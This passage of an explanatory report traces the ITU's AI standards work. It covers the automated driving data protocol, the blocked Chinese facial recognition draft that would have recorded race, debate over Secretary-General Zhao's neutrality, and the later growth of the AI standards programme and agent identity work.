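The group's main technical product was a proposed "automated driving safety data protocol", a common way to describe and report what a driving system perceived, decided and did. ITU's summary of the draft standard based on the protocol lists three kinds of events to identify: collisions, near misses and serious lapses in the software's awareness of a situation, judgment of risk, decision or response.

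These stages closely match the questions about Molly. If the records show that the car detected an object two seconds before the collision, recognized it as a person only half a second before, and then braked at once, the main fault is in perception. If it recognized her two seconds before the collision but braked late, investigators should look at how it judged the risk or chose its response. Without a common record, they would depend on whatever the manufacturer had decided to keep.

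Near misses may be even more useful, because they happen more often than collisions and engineers can learn from them without anyone being hurt. Manufacturers would have to share the data, however, and the 2021 report predicts that some will resist on commercial grounds. Good records also don't make a car safe, since a car that recorded everything the survey asks about could still hit Molly.

The group originally meant to try the protocol at practical demonstrations. "For practical reasons", as the ITU report puts it, it settled for describing three existing projects that monitor automated vehicles and comparing them with the survey results:

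- In Singapore, the research center CETRAN drove a sensor-equipped Mitsubishi on a test track and public roads. It calculated the risk from each nearby road user, using measures such as distance and speed, and added up the results.
- In London, the Smart Mobility Living Lab used roadside equipment as well as sensors on vehicles. It also compared simulated emergency braking for pedestrians with the real thing.
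- In the Netherlands, a project called COLUMBUSS planned to put driverless buses into normal traffic, at a cost of about 10 million euros. Its software would first make its own decisions in the background while a human drove, a method it calls shadow driving.

The Dutch project was still mostly a plan. The report's main editor, Jorrit Kuipers, worked for robotTUNER, which helped start the project and had patented its assessment system. His report calls the method "promising" and predicts that making it a standard would speed up commercial use of self-driving vehicles. Supporting that would require results from other developers' vehicles.

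### A threshold left to others

The group did not set the minimum performance threshold it had aimed for. According to the 2022 report, the resulting standards should provide a framework for assessing performance but let "individual entities" set their own "acceptance thresholds". Those entities could be regulators, insurers, independent safety organizations or manufacturers certifying their own cars. Two of them could therefore use the same measurements and disagree about whether a car should be on the road.

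It would have been hard to agree on a numerical safety threshold. COLUMBUSS argued that a self-driving vehicle should be at least as safe as a competent human driver and rejected what it described as the industry's claim to be twice as safe. The 2021 report warns that comparisons with human drivers are difficult and that the public may not accept a car only slightly better than the average driver. Automated cars could reduce deaths overall and still cause new kinds of accidents that people refuse to tolerate. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is partly a political question, and an expert group open to anyone had no mandate to settle it for governments.

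Governments negotiate vehicle rules at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), so the ITU doesn't make these rules either. UNECE's rules matter well beyond Europe. Its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations has a working party on automated vehicles (GRVA). The ITU group had been cooperating with GRVA experts who were working on how to validate automated driving.

Balcombe presented the report on ethics and law to GRVA in May 2022. The report argued that a new article in the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which allows an automated system to take the driver's place under certain conditions, could have undesirable results. The working party welcomed Balcombe's update, but OICA, the international carmakers' association, objected to the report's reading of the article. Balcombe replied that this reading was the view of the focus group's participants and that the ITU had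 taken no position.

In January 2023, an ITU expert presented the group's final reports, including the data protocol. The minutes on the presentation record no decision to use the protocol. It is unclear whether UNECE's more recent rules on automated driving draw on it, since they could require similar records without adopting the ITU's format.

The ITU has been slow to adopt the protocol. It registered a draft Recommendation in November 2022, with Balcombe as editor, and aimed to finish it by December 2023, but later moved the target to 2025. Its work programme for 2025 to 2028 still listed the draft as "under study" in Study Group 21, which had taken over the work of Study Group 16.

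## Who shaped the ITU's AI standards, and what came of them?

At the October 2019 meeting where Study Group 16 created the driving group, its surveillance experts were working on a draft standard for facial recognition that China Telecom, a state-owned operator, had proposed. In its summary of the meeting, ITU (2019) mentioned the draft only in a list of items that had progressed. Less than two months later, a newspaper reported on leaked documents about the ITU's surveillance work, and several governments set out to stop the draft.

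### What the leaked documents showed

In December 2019, the *Financial Times* article *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* named China Telecom, the equipment maker ZTE and the security camera maker Dahua among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles.

Besides covering how cameras and databases should connect, the facial recognition draft required systems to store features such as race, skin color, birthmarks and scars, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* lists police work, monitoring employees and spotting particular people in crowds among the proposed uses. Systems from different makers can exchange images of faces without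 recording anyone's race, but if a standard requires them to record it, every system that complies can sort people by race.

Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a human rights organization, objected that the ITU meetings that made such standards had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present". She also thought facial recognition was too immature to standardize. China Telecom had taken its proposal directly to a study group, skipping the focus group stage, which outsiders could have joined.

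ITU standards are voluntary, but the *Financial Times* reported that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt them as policy. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights online, told the newspaper that African states tend to go along with proposals from China and the ITU because they lack the resources to write their own. In Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards*, Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said China offers poorer countries equipment and funding on condition that they use its standards.

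A company also benefits if a standard matches what it already sells. In June 2019, the ITU accepted a standard for smart street lights that ZTE and China Mobile had proposed. According to Engadget, the standard reflected the design of ZTE's product, including an option to add video monitoring.

A technical standard is not a policy, but that distinction is a weak defense against critics of this draft, which listed uses for facial recognition and prescribed what to record about people. Axios compared standards to the specification for an MP3 file, which explains how to encode sound but not which sounds to allow. It also pointed out that facial recognition can unlock phones and help find missing people. ITIF's *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Regarding Technical Standard-Setting* (2023), from an American technology think tank, also distinguishes standards from laws, but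 calls for human rights and standards experts to work together.

### How governments stopped the draft

In *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, the legal scholar Wouters follows the dispute through the study group's meetings. Much of it concerned procedure. China wanted to use the ITU's faster approval process, while the European Commission argued for the traditional one, which applies to standards with policy or regulatory implications. The Commission said the draft contained no safeguards for personal data and that nobody could implement it in the EU. The United States, Canada and Australia shared these concerns and questioned whether the ITU had a mandate to set such rules. Romania wanted ethical limits agreed before any standard.

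The Commission got the procedural switch it wanted. The ITU's entry for the draft, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), dates the switch to March 2020. ITU (2020) reported that the experts failed to reach consensus that summer. China Telecom tried again in December, but twenty EU countries, the Commission, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan objected. According to Wouters, a China Telecom employee chaired the December meeting and seemed to have difficulty accepting the lack of consensus.

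In April 2021, 19 European countries and the EU submitted a proposal to end work on the ITU's draft *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021). The United Kingdom submitted its own proposal, and the study group agreed to stop. The group's chair, Noah Luo, who worked for Huawei, reported the decision to the ITU's standardization advisory group and called the draft "controversial" (ITU, 2021).

The outcome partly counters Ansari's criticism, because governments themselves raised privacy and fundamental rights. But they did so more than two years after the ITU registered the project in November 2017, and after the press had reported on it. A data protection expert in the group could have questioned the race field at the start.

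### The surveillance standards that went ahead

Work on other surveillance standards continued. At the meeting that ended the facial recognition draft, the study group sent out three other drafts for approval, covering software-defined cameras, video processing near the camera, and testing of networked surveillance equipment, according to ITU (2021). In December 2022, the ITU approved *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera* (2022), a standard for cameras on 5G networks. Its listed supporters were all Chinese: Huawei, China Telecom, China Mobile, Dahua and a standards institute. The ITU's draft on recognizing vehicles, *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems*, is still under study for 2025 to 2028, on the faster approval route.

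The ITU's (2021) list of proposals for the April 2021 meeting suggests why Chinese organizations had so much influence in this field. Of the 50 latest proposals, 31 had at least one Chinese sponsor. Twelve of the 50 concerned video surveillance. Chinese companies, universities and other public bodies wrote ten of those, and the other two were the European and British requests to end the facial recognition work. Western governments were able to block a text they disliked, but they offered no alternative in these proposals. The approved standards may affect privacy too, since a sharper camera on a faster network can supply images to a facial recognition program even if the ITU has no standard for the program.

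### Did Zhao advance Chinese interests?

Zhao led the ITU throughout this dispute, and some critics saw him as part of a Chinese campaign to control technical standards. Lott (2022) argued in *How China became the standard maker* that Zhao had advanced close cooperation between China and the ITU, which led people to question his loyalties and neutrality. Lott, who worked at the Aspen Institute Germany, based his argument on an agreement with China, Zhao's remarks about Huawei and the number of Chinese officeholders.

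Under Zhao, the ITU signed a memorandum of understanding with China linked to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad. The memorandum was meant to support developing countries. Lott accepts that partnerships to improve connections are common, but objects that the ITU did not address what he describes as China's intention to monopolize future communications infrastructure. The memorandum shows that the ITU under Zhao was willing to associate itself with a Chinese government program, but it is not evidence that he influenced the content of an AI standard.

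Zhao's remarks about Huawei are more damaging to his reputation for neutrality. The United States opposed the use of Huawei's equipment in 5G networks on security grounds. According to Lott, Zhao spoke up for the company and accused the United States of a "loser's attitude". Lott quotes only those words, so it is unclear from his account how broad the accusation was. The head of a UN agency could reasonably ask for evidence before a country excludes a supplier, but disparaging a member state's motives is harder to defend, especially for a former Chinese official talking about a Chinese company.

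The figures on Chinese officeholders cover the ITU as a whole. Lott reports that China headed more study groups than any other country and held the largest share of management posts in focus groups. In September 2018, China held eight of the 39 chair and vice-chair positions in the ITU's bodies on 5G. But Zhao did not appoint the study group leaders. Wouters explains that each sector's governing body chooses them, and for standards that body is an assembly of the members.

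China responds that its share of leadership positions should be roughly equal to that of the United States or the EU. Lott acknowledges that China, the world's second-largest economy, had not reached a proportional share. However, economic size is a questionable basis for choosing chairs, because a chair is supposed to treat all members alike. It is more important that chairs have no stake in the decisions they oversee. The chair of the December 2020 meeting did have a stake, because the chair's employer had proposed the draft under discussion. The conflict of interest would have been just as serious if the chair and the employer had been American.

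Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study for the US standards agency NIST, found that China's participation in ITU-T was disproportionately high and still rising. The Chinese government subsidizes organizations that work on standards, and its official documents tend to measure success by the number of posts and proposals. But Exovera concluded that the effect on international standards bodies "remains unclear". Wouters notes that Western countries long worked closely with their companies to extend their own influence through these bodies.

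Two major Chinese proposals failed while Zhao was in office, which is the best evidence of the limits of his position. They were the facial recognition draft and "New IP", a plan by Huawei, two Chinese operators and China's industry ministry to replace the basic protocols of the internet. About 100 Chinese participants attended a meeting on New IP in December 2020, and Burundi supported the plan on behalf of ten African countries. The EU's members, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan opposed it, and the study group ended the discussion for lack of consensus.

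The three AI focus groups show much less sign of Chinese influence. The networks group's chair came from a German institute, the driving group's chair came from a British company, and the health group worked with WHO. The health and driving groups did report to Study Group 16, which Luo chaired, and he went on to chair its successor (ITU, 2025). But the main weaknesses of the groups' work, such as missing pass marks and slow follow-up, have no obvious connection with China.

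### The AI programme after Zhao

The ITU's members chose Bogdan-Martin, an American, to succeed Zhao at their 2022 conference in Bucharest. Lott saw her election as a result of renewed cooperation between the United States and Europe. The same conference adopted Resolution 214, which guides the ITU's AI programme, according to the ITU's report to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (ITU, 2025). In 2024, the members' standards assembly in New Delhi adopted Resolution 101, which the ITU cites as recognition of its role in setting trusted AI standards.

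The reported number of ITU AI standards has grown quickly. In March 2025, Lamanauskas counted 120 published and 130 under development. By November, the ITU was reporting over 470 "published or in development". Finishing a draft doesn't change the combined total, so the increase must come from new projects or a broader definition of an AI standard.

These standards cover very different subjects. Study Group 16 alone has produced texts on smart speakers, animated "digital humans", AI flight control for civilian drones and the evaluation of deep-learning software. Other groups work on network management, smart cities and the energy use of AI. Counting all the texts together gives an unfinished draft about smart speakers the same weight as the network architecture in Y.3172.

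A count of standards also doesn't measure their use or their effect on safety. Researchers would have to look for a standard in products, purchasing contracts or regulations to know whether people use it, and compare the errors or accidents of systems that do and don't follow it to know whether it makes AI safer. The ITU can gather some of this evidence. In 2021, Luo reported plans for a pilot project to test whether video surveillance products complied with ITU standards and worked together. Such tests would show which products met a standard, but not whether their use was justified.

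The ITU also helped create a database of AI standards, which it announced with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in October 2024 (The Auditor, 2024) and launched in July 2025. Seizo Onoe, who directs the ITU's standardization bureau as Lee did under Zhao, wrote in *AI for Good 2026* that a year later the database also held standards from four other organizations (Onoe, 2026). Two of the four are the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the engineers' association IEEE, where Western companies do much of their standards work. A hospital or ministry can therefore look for suitable standards and spot overlaps in one place, though it would still have to find out elsewhere whether a standard works.

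### A broader case for standards

The ITU's present leaders repeat some of what Zhao said. Onoe writes that standards help companies reach global markets, and that consensus-based standards are about "common understandings and trust", nearly the same words Zhao used in 2021. But they also make claims that Zhao seldom made. At the July 2026 AI for Good summit, Bogdan-Martin described a standard as a way to build a value into how AI operates.

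The facial recognition dispute supports her point but also shows a danger in it. A standard can build in the values of whoever writes it, as China Telecom's draft would have built in racial classification, so it matters who takes part. Lamanauskas said that standards work must be transparent and include civil society, and that the ITU was working with the UN human rights office, ISO and IEC to bring human rights into it. That responds directly to Ansari's criticism, but some ITU records remain closed. For example, the title and sponsors of the 2021 European proposal to end the facial recognition work are public, but only users with an account for ITU members' documents can read the text.

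In July 2026, the ITU launched a focus group on identity and trust for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Bogdan-Martin pointed out that agents may buy, sell and act for people in hospitals and banks without anything like a phone number or passport to identify them. Onoe said that more than half of all internet traffic was already automated.

Identifying AI agents is closer to the ITU's traditional work than judging a medical diagnosis is. The agency already has standards for telephone numbers and for the digital certificates that computers use to identify each other. A common identity system could let a bank check which company operates an agent and whether a customer has authorized it to make a payment. It would also help investigators find out who was responsible if something went wrong. But a correctly identified agent could still misinterpret its instructions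 or pay the wrong person, so the bank would need to test the agent's behavior separately.

The new group's work could become a standard within about 18 months, as the network group's architecture did, or stay a draft for years, like the driving group's data protocol. Companies are already deploying agents, so if an identity standard takes years, they will probably have built their own incompatible systems by then.
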